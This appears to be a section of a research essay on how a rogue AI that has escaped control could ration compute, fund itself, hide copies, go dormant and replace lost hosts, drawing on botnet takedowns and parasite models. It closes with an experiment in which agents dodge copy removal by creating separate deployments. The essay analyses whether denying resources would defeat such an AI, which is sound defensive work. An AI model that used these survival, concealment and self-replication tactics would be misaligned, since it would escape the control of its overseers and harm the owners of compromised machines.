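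## What a rogue AI could ration

If a rogue AI loses some of its accelerators, it can run fewer copies, run them more slowly, let them reason for less time before they act, or switch to a smaller model. It can also stop its research into better versions of itself and give up its backup copies. The claim that it has nothing to ration is therefore false. A narrower claim, that it can give up very little without harming itself, is harder to dismiss. Whether that claim is true depends on how much compute each cut saves and how much it harms the AI.

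### Getting by on fewer chips

The easiest way for a rogue AI to save computing power is to process many texts at once on each chip. To produce each word or piece of a word, an accelerator must read the model's weights from memory, which takes much longer than the arithmetic when it runs a single agent. If it works on many texts at once, it reads the weights once and uses them for every text. *Fewer Bits, More Tries* (Galanti, Susskind and Malach, 2026) estimates from Nvidia's specifications that an A100 can work on about 153 texts at once, and an H100 on about 295, before arithmetic becomes the bottleneck. The practical number will often be lower, because each text needs its own working memory.

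An AI that runs only a few agents on each chip has idle capacity, much as German factories did when they worked a single shift. It could lose half its chips, move the agents onto the other half, and lose little output. An AI whose chips are already full could not do this. Stopping a few agents on a busy chip also saves no rent, because the AI pays for whole chips.

A rogue AI loses almost nothing by slowing down when the work has no deadline. If half the chips have to do all the work, a week's research takes two weeks. But customers may go elsewhere in the meantime, and the owner of a vulnerable machine may fix it.

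Shorter reasoning also saves compute, since recent models often write thousands of words before they answer. In *Quantization Inflates Reasoning*, Lian, Krichene and colleagues (2026) tried to shorten the reasoning of a small, compressed Qwen model on 100 programming tasks. Telling the model not to think reduced its reasoning by 16 percent, and it still solved 90 of the tasks. Telling it not to restate anything reduced its reasoning by 30 percent, but it solved only 81. Some of the reasoning was evidently unnecessary, though perhaps not much.

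The largest savings come from shrinking the model. Quantisation, the compression mentioned earlier, stores each parameter in 8 or 4 bits instead of 16. The table gives accuracy on questions about patients' records (*Automating Clinical Information Retrieval from Finnish Electronic Health Records*, 2026), data-engineering tasks (*Evaluating Local Language Model Agents for Data Engineering*, 2026), and the use of software tools over several steps (Lian and colleagues).

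| Model and task | 16 bits | 4 bits | 3 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 70 billion parameters, patients' records | 95.3% | 92.1% | not tested |
| Qwen3, 30 billion, patients' records | 95.1% | 94.1% | not tested |
| Qwen3.5, 9 billion, data engineering | 81.3% | 80.0% | not tested |
| Qwen3, 30 billion, software tools | 55.9% | 54.1% | 47.3% |
| Qwen3, 4 billion, software tools | 52.1% | 50.9% | 31.4% |

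At 4 bits, the Llama model's peak memory use fell from 148.2 gigabytes to 53.6, so it would fit on one 80-gigabyte card instead of two. The 9-billion-parameter Qwen model needed about 6.5 gigabytes, which many gaming PCs have.

However, an AI could not assume that a compressed copy works. In the tests on patients' records, the same Llama model scored only 65.1 percent at 8 bits, far worse than at 4, and a related model fell from 94.8 percent to 11.2 percent. According to *Towards Green AI* (2026), 8-bit models mostly stay within 2.5 percent of full accuracy, so the particular compression method was probably at fault. *Quantization Degradation in Large Language Models* (2026), which covers 76 compressed configurations, also attributes the loss to the model's size, the method and the task as well as the number of bits. A careful AI would prepare and test its compressed copies before it lost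 the hardware needed to run the full ones.

Models compressed by quantisation also tend to reason for longer. Lian and colleagues found that a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model wrote 4 to 14 percent more reasoning when compressed to 4 bits with the better methods. A compressed 4-billion-parameter model took 292 seconds to finish a set of problems that the full version finished in 285. Quantisation lets an AI fit into less memory, but it does not reliably make it faster.

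Distillation, in which a developer trains a smaller model (the student) to imitate a larger one (the teacher), can shrink a model further. In *Scaling Laws for Task-Specific LLM Distillation* (2026), the best students at 16 percent of the teacher's size scored about 0.77 on the task they had trained for, with a loss of about 0.08 from the shrinking itself. But *Knowledge Distillation Must Account for What It Loses* (2026) points out that a student can match its teacher's headline score and still lose abilities that nobody measured, such as declining to answer when it is unsure. If a rogue AI distilled itself, the unmeasured loss might include the AI's aims. Like the developers it had escaped from, the AI would have to check whether a new model would do what the AI intended. Distillation also takes compute, so the AI would have to do it before a shortage began.

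A small model can make up for some of its weakness by trying repeatedly. Galanti and colleagues let a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model attempt each programming task eight times in parallel, ran the attempts against visible tests and picked one that passed. On four sets of tasks, it matched or beat single attempts by a 32-billion-parameter model, using less than a quarter of the memory. This works only when the right answer can be recognised and wrong ones carry no penalty. Even then, 57 percent of the tasks in the hardest set had no correct answer after 500 attempts. Failed attempts are probably riskier in a rogue AI's most important tasks than in programming exercises. For example, the first failed attempt to break into a guarded network may alert its defenders.

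### What an AI has instead of a civilian sector

A rogue AI has no equivalent of the motorists in the oil example. It presumably started each activity because it expected it to help, so any cut loses some of that help.

Some cuts would harm a rogue AI only later, though. An AI that stops its research still works as well as before, and falls behind only as defenders improve and other AI systems overtake it. States at war make the same kind of sacrifice when they stop building houses or put off road repairs. So the AI does have resources it can reallocate, but they come from investment in its own future. Olson's argument applies here too, since the AI would drop its least promising research first.

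Spare copies protect a rogue AI against losses, so giving them up does more harm if the next loss comes soon. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) models groups of AI systems that share weights and infrastructure and can therefore all fail at once. A group that invests in recovering without human help has less left for making new copies. The model rests on assumptions, without data on how real systems recover, but it describes a choice that a rogue AI would face. If the AI responds to a first loss by using its spare machines for paid work, it has less protection against a second, and an attacker who expects this could strike again quickly, as the bombers did at Leuna. Spares also need to be out of reach of whatever destroys the working copies. For example, a provider that closes an account also shuts down any spares in it.

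An AI might have something closer to a civilian sector if it spent compute on an activity that it valued for its own sake and that did not help keep it running, such as proving theorems. An economist would call that consumption. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face were using their compute to look for test answers, which did not help them survive. An AI like that could cut a great deal if it put survival first. But it would have a reason to do so only if it expected to return to the activity later, because otherwise it would be giving up its goal to protect the means of pursuing it.

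### An invented budget

The figures in this example are invented. A rogue AI rents 1,000 accelerators at $2 an hour each, which is $48 a day each and $48,000 a day in total. It uses 400 of them for paid work, and each of these brings in $120 a day, just enough to cover the rent on all 1,000. It uses another 200 for security, hiding its copies and watching for investigators. It uses 300 for research and keeps spare copies of itself on the last 100.

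Suppose providers then close half the accounts, leaving the AI with 500 accelerators and a rent of $24,000 a day. It keeps 200 on security and reallocates the other 300 to paid work, which brings in $36,000 a day. It survives, with $12,000 a day to spare, by giving up its research and spare copies. It could keep a little of both, since 200 accelerators on paid work would cover the rent and leave 100 free.

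The AI has one advantage over a blockaded state, which is that it stops paying for rented accelerators when it loses them. If each working accelerator earns more than its rent, a smaller fleet can still support itself, as long as it earns enough to cover the costs that do not shrink with the fleet. If security always takes 200 accelerators, a fleet of N accelerators has earnings of 120 × (N − 200), which cover its rent of 48 × N only if N is at least 334. With fewer accelerators, the AI has to weaken its security or spend its savings.

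Now suppose the AI keeps all 1,000 accelerators but the rent triples to $144 a day each. An accelerator on paid work still earns only $120 a day, so no division of the compute between paid work and security would cover the rent. Even with every accelerator on paid work, the AI would take in $120,000 a day and owe $144,000. Returning half of them would halve the loss, but each remaining accelerator would still lose $24 a day.

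| Situation | Paid work | Security | Research and spares | Income per day | Rent per day | Balance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 400 | 200 | 400 | $48,000 | $48,000 | 0 |
| Supply halved | 300 | 200 | 0 | $36,000 | $24,000 | +$12,000 |
| Rent doubled | 800 | 200 | 0 | $96,000 | $96,000 | 0 |
| Rent tripled | 1,000 | 0 | 0 | $120,000 | $144,000 | −$24,000 |

A rogue AI that loses some of its compute can still choose how to use the remaining machines that earn more than they cost. If defenders remove that margin, every machine loses money and the AI has no useful choices left. Defenders could also do this without changing the rent, if customers or payment companies refused to deal with the AI and its earnings fell below $48 per accelerator.

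Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) set out the same condition for a self-supporting AI in *Self-Sovereign Agent*. Its expected revenue has to cover all its running costs, including compute, tools, transaction fees and failed attempts. They found little evidence that agents could do this for long. In one test, a leading agent completed only 2.5 percent of realistic freelance projects. Another agent reportedly earned about $200 in a week from 2,000 blog posts. That is about $29 a day, which is not enough to rent one accelerator in the example. Both results date from 2025, and models have improved a lot since then.

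Better models would not necessarily widen the margin, because rivals would have them too. Robin Hanson's *The Age of Em* describes a future economy of emulated human brains, in which anyone can copy the minds and they work for near-subsistence wages. Similarly, if any comparable model can do the work a rogue AI sells, competition could push the price towards the cost of the compute. A lawful company would pay the same rent and would not need 200 accelerators to hide itself. The example is probably also too favourable to the AI because it assumes that the AI can double its paid work without lowering its price.

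If the AI steals machines instead of renting them, the victims pay for them and a rise in rental prices does not affect it. It does have to work to break in and to find a new machine whenever an owner evicts it. If capturing a machine takes one accelerator a day and the owner notices after ten days, a tenth of the fleet is always busy replacing lost machines. If owners notice after one day, the whole fleet is busy replacing machines and no compute is left for anything else. The AI's margin is then measured in compute rather than dollars, and defenders can reduce it by detecting intrusions sooner. Stolen money would let the AI rent machines at a loss. A theft of $10 million would pay the original $48,000 a day for about seven months with no earnings.

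### The minimum operating requirement and dormancy

A rogue AI can ration hardware only down to what one copy needs, because a machine that can hold only half of a model can't run it. The trillion-parameter model in the earlier example needs sixteen accelerators per copy. With 32 accelerators the AI can run two copies, with 31 it can run one, and with 15 it can run none. Quantising the model to half a byte per parameter would reduce the minimum to about eight. With fewer than that, the AI could keep part of the weights in ordinary memory or on disk, but it would run many times more slowly, perhaps too slowly to deal with the people looking for it.

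The accelerators that run one copy also have to be close together, because they exchange data constantly. They normally sit in the same server, or at least in the same building. An AI with sixteen accelerators in sixteen cities has enough total memory but may be unable to run one copy of a large model at a useful speed. In that case, it would need a smaller model that fits on one accelerator.

An AI with too little compute to run can still lie dormant, since a terabyte of weights fits on an ordinary disk. If compute becomes available again in five years, the AI can start from the same file. A blockaded population can't wait like this because it has to eat, and hunger limits how long its government can hold out. Defenders would have to keep denying the AI compute for as long as any copy of the file existed, though the AI would do no harm while dormant.

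A dormant AI earns nothing and cannot react to events. While it waits, its accounts lapse, its stolen passwords stop working, and defences improve. If its aim has a deadline, waiting past that date is pointless. The AI also cannot wake itself, so a human helper or a small program on an ordinary server has to do it. Such a program seems feasible. *Self-replicating seedbox servers using programmable money* (2026) describes EternalSeedBox, software that buys a commercial server with Bitcoin and installs a new copy of itself there. A similar program could monitor the price of accelerators and rent some when they became cheap enough. But it would have to stay online and have access to money, so investigators would have something to look for.

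### Savings

For an AI that rents compute, the most important stock is money. *ClawCoin* (2026), which proposes a currency for AI agents, models an agent's next balance as its current balance plus revenue minus operating costs. An agent that cannot pay is in effect offline. If rents triple, the AI's savings also buy only a third as much compute.

How long the savings last depends mostly on how far the AI shrinks. Suppose the AI in the example has $1 million when the rent triples. If it keeps 200 accelerators on security and puts 800 to paid work, it loses $48,000 a day and runs out of money in three weeks. If it shrinks to a model that fits on one accelerator, it pays $144 a day and can run for 19 years without earning anything. A copy that needs sixteen accelerators would last about fourteen months.

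Removing the margin would therefore end the fleet, but one small copy could keep running on its savings for a very long time. To stop that copy, defenders would have to get providers to refuse its money. Qu and colleagues call the host a choke point because an agent tied to one host or account stops when somebody shuts that host or account down, whatever the agent's balance.

Hardware that is already paid for is a better reserve in this respect. If a helper keeps two accelerators under a desk, a rise in rental prices does not change the cost of running them. Stored weights cost even less to keep, but they preserve only the AI's ability to start again and do not replace lost compute.

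### Who decides what to cut

A government that rations has to decide who gives up what, then use taxes, orders or persuasion to get it from people who would rather keep it. Copies of one AI might not need any of this. If they all have the same aims, the copy whose work matters least can agree to stop. In *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, Carl Shulman argues that evolutionary pressures could favour groups of related brain emulations whose members are ready to sacrifice themselves for the group. He made the same argument about AI software in a talk, *Evolutionary pressures on the values of brain emulations or artificial intelligence*. In his commentary, *Shulman On Superorgs*, Hanson makes the more general point that coordination can bring huge gains and that shared values make it easier. But Shulman notes that copies diverge once they are made. A copy that has spent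 a year hiding in one company's network may rate its own work more highly than the other copies do.

In one experiment, copies with separate resources behaved more like separate agents that sometimes help each other than like a single agent. Zhang and Shang (2026), in *AI Agent Economics*, put six initially identical agents into each of 24 simulated worlds and gave each agent its own balance of energy. The agents lost energy to a daily charge, earned more by solving security puzzles, and dropped out when their balance reached zero. In the main comparison of 12 worlds, they made 86 transfers to one another. Some of these look like rationing, since 32 of the 34 transfers to agents that could not have met the next day's charge were enough to cover it. But agents in two of the worlds transferred nothing, and elsewhere they made loans and traded votes for access to work.

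Fewer days passed with no work assigned when an elected agent could assign the puzzles than when the software assigned them at random, but the elected agents also gave themselves more of the work. The experiment gave each agent a reason to protect its own balance, so a rogue AI whose copies shared one balance might do better. Rewording the instructions made little difference, while making the energy purely symbolic cut transfers from 41 to 1. This suggests that who holds the resources may matter as much as the goals the agents are given.

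Qu and colleagues describe three ways for copies of an AI to hold money: each copy has its own wallet, all copies share one wallet, or each copy keeps a private wallet and pays a tax on its surplus. A shared wallet makes it easy to move money to wherever it is most useful, but anyone who blocks the wallet affects every copy. Independent wallets avoid that risk, but one copy can run short while another has plenty.

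Hidden copies of a rogue AI have to send messages and payments to pool their resources, and an investigator who finds one copy can follow these to the others. Defenders can also close a shared channel, as OpenAI did with the repositories its agents used for messages. Copies that never contact each other are harder to trace, but then a copy with spare compute cannot help one that is running out.

Copies of a rogue AI could follow the same budgeting rules even if they couldn't communicate. *The Agent Economy* (2026) suggests that agents could use automatic rules, such as spending fixed shares on different purposes, keeping a minimum reserve and reinvesting any surplus. Every copy could carry a rule to stop research when income falls below rent, and to go dormant when its savings fall below a month's costs. Each copy could then predict what the others would do.

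*Math for AI safety* (2026) covers some of the theory behind this kind of coordination. It explains how two programs that can read each other's code can cooperate in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player does better by betraying the other. A simple version cooperates only with exact copies of itself, so it refuses a program that does the same thing but has different formatting. It would also refuse a quantised copy of itself. A more sophisticated program, FairBot, cooperates if it can prove that the other program will cooperate. These results are about programs simple enough for such proofs, and nobody can yet prove much about what a large neural network will do.

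Even if hidden copies agreed perfectly on the rules, each could economise only on its own. If twenty copies each had half an accelerator's worth of idle capacity, they could not use those rules to combine it into the ten accelerators that one important task needs. German firms that in 1945 still had steel but could not get coal were in a similar position.

### Hiding, improving and gathering resources

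An online essay, *Contradictory tasks of rogue AI*, argues that an escaped AI has to hide, improve itself, and gather money, allies and computers, and that these tasks interfere with each other. Large training runs make it easier to notice, but without them it gains no advantage over other AI systems. Gathering resources also makes it more visible and takes effort away from improvement. On this argument, it would lose ground to an AI that pretends to be loyal and works with the owner of a large AI company, since that AI doesn't need to hide its training.

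The essay concedes that an escaped AI could alternate between hiding and training or gathering resources. The delay matters because other AI projects keep advancing in the meantime. A commenter objected that large training runs are easy to keep secret, since companies such as SSI and Thinking Machines have trained models without publishing any details. The reply was that whoever supplies their data centres presumably knows who is buying.

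That reply is fair, but it shows only that a supplier knows it has a customer. If the supplier believes it is dealing with an ordinary start-up, it has no reason to object to a training run. An AI that rented machines under a convincing false identity could perhaps hide and improve itself at the same time, though its payments and paperwork would have to pass checks. Doing both would be much harder on stolen machines, because training would keep the chips busy day and night and the owner would be more likely to notice.

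Even if training never exposed the AI, the three tasks would still compete for compute. In the invented budget, the AI survived losing half its supply because security needed only 200 accelerators. If investigators got better at finding its copies and security took 300, the AI would need at least 500 accelerators to cover its rent, up from 334. It would then have just enough compute to hide and pay rent, with none left for research or spare copies, and losing one more accelerator would put it into deficit.

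## Replacing lost hosts: the comparison with parasites and malware

An AI that steals its machines can respond to a loss by stealing others, without giving anything up. How well this works depends on how quickly the AI finds new hosts compared with how quickly it loses old ones. Ecologists have a simple model of this balance for animals and plants, and security researchers have measured how fast criminal networks recover after police raids. One experiment from 2026 tested AI agents directly.

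### A model of spread and eviction

In 1969 the ecologist Richard Levins modelled insect pests living in scattered fields. The insects in any one field eventually die out, but the pest persists in the region if insects from occupied fields reach empty ones often enough. Software that moves between machines can persist in the same way.

Let p be the share of suitable hosts that the AI occupies. Each occupied host would yield c new hosts a week if every machine it tried were open and empty, and a share e of the occupied hosts evict the AI each week. D is the share of hosts that defenders have closed for good, for example by repairing the flaw that the AI uses to get in. Then p changes at the rate

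dp/dt = cp(1 − D − p) − ep

The first term represents the hosts gained, and the second represents the hosts lost. The first includes the factor 1 − D − p because attempts on closed or already occupied machines gain nothing. The two terms balance when p = 1 − D − e/c. If this value is zero or less, the AI dies out, because it loses hosts faster than it can replace them, no matter how few it has left.

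Suppose c is 0.5 and e is 0.2 (both values are invented). If defenders close no hosts, the AI ends up occupying 60 percent of them (1 − 0.2/0.5). If they close 30 percent, it ends up with 30 percent of all hosts, half as many as before. If they close 60 percent, it disappears, even though 40 percent of the hosts are still open to it.

The state in the oil example did much better because it gave up its least valuable uses first. The table applies the same percentage cuts to both. The state's column uses the values given earlier for private use, industry and the army.

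| Oil or hosts cut off | Value the state loses | Hosts the AI still occupies | Share of its hosts the AI loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 5% | 45% | 25% |
| 30% | 11% | 30% | 50% |
| 45% | 20% | 15% | 75% |
| 60% | 36% | 0% | 100% |

The damage to the state is smaller than the loss of supply, but the damage to the AI is larger than its loss of hosts to closure, because every closed host also wastes some of its attempts to spread. When a share D of all hosts is closed, the AI loses a share D/(1 − e/c) of the hosts it occupies, which is never less than D. For an AI that spreads very fast, the loss is close to D. If c were 5, the AI would start on 96 percent of all hosts, and it would lose 31 percent of those if 30 percent of all hosts were closed.

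The comparison slightly overstates the AI's losses, because the AI can also ration its remaining hosts. If its tasks varied in value as much as the uses of oil did, an AI that lost half its hosts would lose 25 percent of the tasks' value, which is still more than twice what the state loses from the same cut.

The full damage also takes time to appear. If defenders close 30 percent of hosts at random, the AI immediately drops from 60 percent of hosts to 42 percent, then shrinks to 32 percent over the next ten weeks. German ball-bearing output, by contrast, fell sharply after the raids on Schweinfurt and then recovered. The AI's decline is very slow when defenders close barely enough hosts to eliminate it. With exactly 60 percent of hosts closed, it would still occupy about 3 percent of hosts after a year. Defenders who judged the campaign after a month might wrongly conclude that it had failed.

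Instead of closing hosts, defenders could halve the AI's long-run number of hosts by raising the eviction rate from 0.2 to 0.35. A single purge has no long-run effect unless it removes every copy. If defenders evict the AI from nine-tenths of its hosts but leave the hosts open, it is back to nine-tenths of its original number in about fifteen weeks.

### Uneven hosts and stored copies

Real hosts differ in how quickly their owners evict the AI, and a few slow ones may sustain it on all the others. Suppose that a fifth of the hosts belong to careless owners, who take twenty weeks on average to evict the AI, and the rest belong to careful owners, who take two and a half weeks. With c still at 0.5, the AI occupies about 45 percent of all hosts. If defenders close a fifth of the hosts at random, its share settles at 29 percent. If they close the careless fifth, the AI dies out, because the careful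 owners evict it as fast as it can spread among their hosts.

A public appeal to fix a flaw probably reaches careful owners first. If only careful owners respond, fixing a fifth of the hosts still leaves the AI on 33 percent, so the number of hosts fixed is a poor measure of progress.

Stored weights change the model more fundamentally. A dormant copy that a helper or a small program can restart is like an insect population outside the region from which a few insects keep arriving. Suppose restarted copies capture 1 percent of the open, empty hosts each week. Closing 60 percent of hosts then no longer eliminates the AI, which would still occupy 8 percent of all hosts. Even with 80 percent closed, it would occupy nearly 2 percent. Defenders can make the AI rare by closing hosts, but it can come back as long as somebody or something keeps restarting it.

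The model also assumes that c, e and D stay fixed, but both sides learn. Defenders get faster at recognising the AI, and the AI finds new flaws that let it back into hosts the defenders thought they had closed. No formula predicts which side will learn faster. The best available evidence comes from criminals whom the police have raided more than once.

### What happened after botnet takedowns

A botnet is a set of infected computers (bots) that criminals control through servers. Botnets resemble the AI in the model because they run on strangers' machines and replace the ones they lose. Investigators usually attack the servers because a botnet may have hundreds of servers but hundreds of thousands of bots.

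McColo, a Californian hosting company, hosted the servers that controlled six major botnets. On 11 November 2008, after a Washington Post investigation, the two firms that connected McColo to the internet cut it off, and spam fell around the world. *How much did shutting down McColo help?* (Clayton, 2009) confirmed this using email data from a British internet provider with about 150,000 customers. On some days before the shutdown, the provider rejected 900,000 messages because they were sent to nonexistent addresses. Afterwards it rejected about 50,000 a day.

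Estimates of the worldwide fall in spam ranged from 5 to 90 percent. Spamhaus' *Another one bytes the dust* puts it at about 60 percent and suggests that the lowest estimates came from firms that counted spam only after blocklists had removed most of what botnets send. According to Martin (2009), in *Spam levels recover*, volumes began to rise after two weeks but took four months to reach their old level. Internet News' *Spammers Working to Regain Lost Ground* reports that by mid-January, spam to businesses was at 156 percent of its level on the day after the shutdown. If it had first fallen by 70 percent, the figure quoted for the industry, it had recovered to just under half its original volume.

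The infected computers had survived. When McColo found another provider on 15 November and got back online for a few hours, its bots started sending spam again. The attack therefore had more in common with the bombing of German railways than with the closing of hosts in Levins's model, because it left the resources in place but stopped anyone from directing them. American Banker's *Spam Takes a Holiday With Host Takedown* also reports signs that bots in the Srizbi botnet carried instructions for contacting other servers if they lost their own.

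Police went further against Emotet, a botnet whose operators sold other criminals access to infected computers. In January 2021, authorities in eight countries took control of its servers from the inside and redirected the infected machines to servers under police control (Eurojust, *World’s most dangerous malware EMOTET disrupted through global action*, 2021). WeLiveSecurity (2021) reports that there were about 700 servers. On 25 April, the police used this control to uninstall Emotet from every infected computer they could reach.

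Emotet came back in November, almost ten months after the raid. According to The Record's *Emotet botnet returns after law enforcement mass-uninstall operation* (2021), its operators got help from the gang behind the TrickBot botnet, who installed Emotet on computers that TrickBot had already infected. In the model's terms, the police had cleared Emotet from its hosts without closing them, and an ally provided the first new hosts. A rogue AI could restart from stored weights in much the same way if someone who already controlled suitable machines let it run on them.

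The new Emotet was much smaller. Black Lotus Labs' *Emotet Redux* (2022) counted about 130,000 infected machines between November 2021 and early March 2022, against more than 1.6 million in the botnet's earlier life. The earlier count presumably covers a longer period, so the real gap may be narrower. The operators had working controllers in November, but the number of bots grew little until mid-January. They could evidently set up servers much faster than they could find new victims. Emotet also went quiet by itself from July to November 2022 and then resumed on a large scale, according to ITPro's *Hundreds of thousands of Emotet attacks spotted daily after four-month hiatus*.

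Black Lotus Labs also found that Emotet's main controllers lasted 38 days on average in 2019 and 29 days after Emotet returned. If they disappeared at a steady rate, those averages imply weekly losses of about 18 and 24 percent, so an e of 0.2 is realistic for a criminal server. But operators may have retired some of these servers themselves, and the bots probably lasted a different length of time.

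Lumma, a service for stealing passwords, recovered faster. In May 2025, Microsoft and law enforcement agencies seized or blocked about 2,300 of its web domains. Microsoft had counted some 394,000 infected Windows computers over the previous two months. By July, the security firm Trend Micro was reporting that Lumma was again targeting nearly as many accounts as usual.

| Takedown | What defenders took | First effect | Recovery |
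|---|---|---|---|
| McColo, November 2008 | Controllers of six botnets | Spam down about 60% | Four months |
| Emotet, January 2021 | About 700 servers, then the malware itself | Botnet gone | Back after ten months, much smaller |
| Lumma, May 2025 | About 2,300 domains | Service disrupted | About two months |

The longest interruption followed the only operation that also cleaned the infected machines. That fits the model, but three cases are too few to establish a pattern, and they also differ in how many people the police arrested and how much money the operators had.

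### What raided criminals learned

The most careful study of recovery is *Assessing the Aftermath* (Vu, Kristoff and colleagues, 2025). It followed two waves of seizures of booters, websites that customers pay to knock other sites offline by flooding them with traffic. Some of the team had helped the police prepare the operation, so they had little reason to understate its success.

On 14 December 2022, the FBI seized 49 domains belonging to 48 booters, about half of those in business. Twenty-five of the booters came back under other addresses, half of them within 19 hours, and the other 23 never returned. On 5 May 2023, the authorities seized the domains of eleven booters, nine of which they had also targeted in December, and all eleven came back.

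The returning operators had become better prepared. The median time from registering a new address to having a working site was 8 hours in the first wave, and 1 hour in the second for the nine booters in both waves. Operators had also moved some of their business beyond easy reach of the American authorities, and the share of seized domains with American registrars fell from 88 percent in December to 69 percent in May. However, the median booter was offline for longer in May (42 hours, against 19 in December), and the groups are too small for a reliable statistical comparison.

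Some operators had prepared before their first raid. *DDoS Hide & Seek* (2019) studied an earlier operation, in which the FBI seized 15 booters in December 2018. The operator of one had registered a spare domain that June and left it unused. Three days after the seizure, the spare was among the million most visited sites on the web, and customers could log in with their old passwords. A spare domain costs a few dollars, so keeping one is much easier than keeping spare accelerators.

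Vu and colleagues also counted attacks using records from decoy machines, which imitate the badly configured computers that booters exploit. After the first wave, weekly attacks fell from about 45,000 to 25,000 in one set of decoys and from 80,000 to 40,000 in another. They recovered within about six weeks. The seizures may not account for the entire fall, because attacks often decline around Christmas. The second wave had no statistically significant effect.

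Whether this is strong evidence that input denial fails depends on what counts as survival. The market recovered in six weeks, but nearly half the booters in the first wave closed for good, and those that returned had 80 to 90 percent fewer visitors than before. The two largest booters in the market survived both waves, and new small ones made up for the losses. A single rogue AI is comparable to one booter, and it would gain nothing if a different AI took over its business. The recovery of the whole market would be the right comparison only if many rogue AIs were active, or if one AI cared about its copies and imitators as much as about itself.

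The same caution applies to spam. *Analyzing the aftermath of the McColo shutdown* (2009) found that the volume of spam had recovered but the number of spammers had decreased, so the recovery in volume doesn't show that each of the original six botnets had recovered.

Learning may also have contributed less than it appears to the return of all eleven booters in May. Operators who found the business too risky had mostly left after December, so the second wave hit a more determined group. Defenders who repeatedly attack a rogue AI's copies might see a similar effect. The first attacks would catch the badly hidden copies, and later ones would succeed less often even if no copy had learned anything.

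### Using a host without losing it

A parasite that takes too much from its host may kill the host before spreading to another. In the early 1980s, the epidemiologists Roy Anderson and Robert May set out this trade-off mathematically. The number of new hosts infected from each existing one is the parasite's rate of transmission multiplied by the time the infection lasts. Heavier exploitation often raises the transmission rate but shortens the infection, so the most successful parasite may be one of intermediate severity. Their best-known case is the myxoma virus, which the Australian authorities released in 1950 to control rabbits. It killed more than 99 percent of infected rabbits at first, but milder strains had become more common within a few years. Rabbits infected with these strains lived longer, which gave mosquitoes more time to pick up the virus.

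A rogue AI would face the same choice about how hard to work a stolen processor. Suppose, with invented numbers, that it uses a share x of the processor to look for new hosts and finds 1.5x of them a week. The owner is more likely to notice heavy use, so suppose also that the eviction rate is 0.1 + 0.9x².

| Share of the processor used | Weeks before eviction | New hosts found | Hosts occupied in the long run |
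|---|---|---|---|
| One tenth | 9.2 | 1.4 | 27% |
| One third | 5 | 2.5 | 60% |
| Two thirds | 2 | 2 | 50% |
| All | 1 | 1.5 | 33% |

The AI does best by using a third of each processor, which gives the c of 0.5 and e of 0.2 in the first example. Using the whole processor would leave it with little more than half as many hosts. But restraint helps only because it delays eviction. If the defenders searched every machine so often that the eviction rate was 0.4 + 0.9x², the AI would do better to use two-thirds of each processor and spread before it was evicted. It would then occupy only 20 percent of the hosts, and its heavier use would also make it easier to notice.

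Criminals already practise this kind of restraint. Some cryptocurrency-mining malware limits its share of the victim's processor, or stops when the user opens the task manager. Botnet operators seem to have learned it from the McColo takedown. According to Martin, Google's researchers thought that spammers had begun sending less from each botnet, or running botnets below full capacity, to avoid another takedown.

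A large model would be harder to hide than mining software. Mining software can slow down and leave the rest of the machine to its owner, but a model keeps its weights in memory even when idle. The smaller Palisade model would fill about two-thirds of an accelerator's memory whether it used a tenth of the processor or all of it. An owner who then started a large job would get an out-of-memory error and might investigate. The AI could remove itself from the accelerator whenever the owner needed it, but then it could run only while the owner wasn't using the accelerator.

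### Large models have few possible hosts

Emotet could run on an ordinary Windows computer, so it had hundreds of millions of possible hosts. A large model needs accelerators, so each machine it tries is less likely to be a usable host. Suppose that each copy of an AI tries 5,000 machines a week at random, one machine in a thousand has the right hardware, and the AI can break into a tenth of those. Each copy then gains half a host a week, which is again a c of 0.5. If a larger model can run on only one machine in ten thousand, c falls to 0.05. With an e of 0.2, that AI cannot sustain itself even if defenders have closed off none of its possible hosts.

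An AI could narrow its search for new hosts by looking for services that advertise their hardware, or by buying stolen passwords for companies that own accelerators. But those machines are expensive to leave idle, so their owners have more reason to monitor them than a household has to monitor its PC. Many also belong to a small number of cloud companies, any one of which could shut down a large share of the AI's hosts. A program that uses its victims' models, like the one Symantec reported, largely avoids the shortage of suitable hardware.

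On the other hand, a rogue AI could survive as a single copy on one or two servers. Emotet's operators needed many infected computers because they were selling access to them. Levins's model is a poor guide to such small numbers of hosts, because it treats p as a smooth average and leaves out chance. An AI with one host and an e of 0.2 has a one-in-five chance of losing it in any week. With five hosts, it has about a 1 in 3,000 chance of losing them all in the same week, if the evictions are independent. If all five hosts have the same security flaw or the same cloud provider, the AI may well lose them all at once.

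Botnets also have human operators outside the network, which a rogue AI might lack. The takedowns of McColo, Emotet and Lumma removed servers, domains or malware, but enough of the operators remained free to rent new servers and start again. An AI that exists only on its hosts may have nobody to rebuild it once its last running copy is gone. Until then, it may be in a stronger position than a botnet, because any single copy of a sufficiently capable AI could in principle rebuild the whole network, whereas an infected PC cannot rebuild Emotet. Since every copy would be a controller, defenders could not defeat such an AI by seizing a few hundred controllers.

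An AI could give up that advantage to save hardware, by running its model on only a few of the machines it infected, as the experimental worm could. Those few machines would then matter as much as McColo's servers did.

### An agent whose copies kept disappearing

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, tested how AI agents respond when something keeps taking their resources away. Each agent ran as a service on a cluster of computers managed by Kubernetes, a system that starts and stops programs on request. The researchers told each agent to keep the service available and warned it that the cluster was short of resources and might shut down running copies. An automatic process then kept reducing the number of copies in the agent's deployment, the group of copies that Kubernetes manages together.

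An agent could ask Kubernetes for more copies in the same deployment, but the process would remove those too. The lasting solution was to create a separate deployment that the process did not touch. The table gives results for seven of the 21 model variants. Every percentage is a multiple of ten, which suggests ten runs for each.

| Model | Started at least one new copy | Moved to a separate deployment | Went beyond three copies |
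|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 90% | 50% | 80% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 40% | 90% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 100% | 20% | 80% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 100% | 0% | 70% |
| Qwen2.5, 72 billion parameters | 80% | 0% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 20% | 0% | 0% |

Fourteen of the 21 variants never managed the move. In one failed run, the larger Qwen2.5 model repeatedly requested nine copies as the number fell, replacing them where they were certain to be lost again. Claude 3.7 Sonnet made the opposite mistake in one run. It created a safe deployment, then an unnecessary second one when the old deployment kept shrinking. Surplus copies would give a real defender more chances to detect the model.

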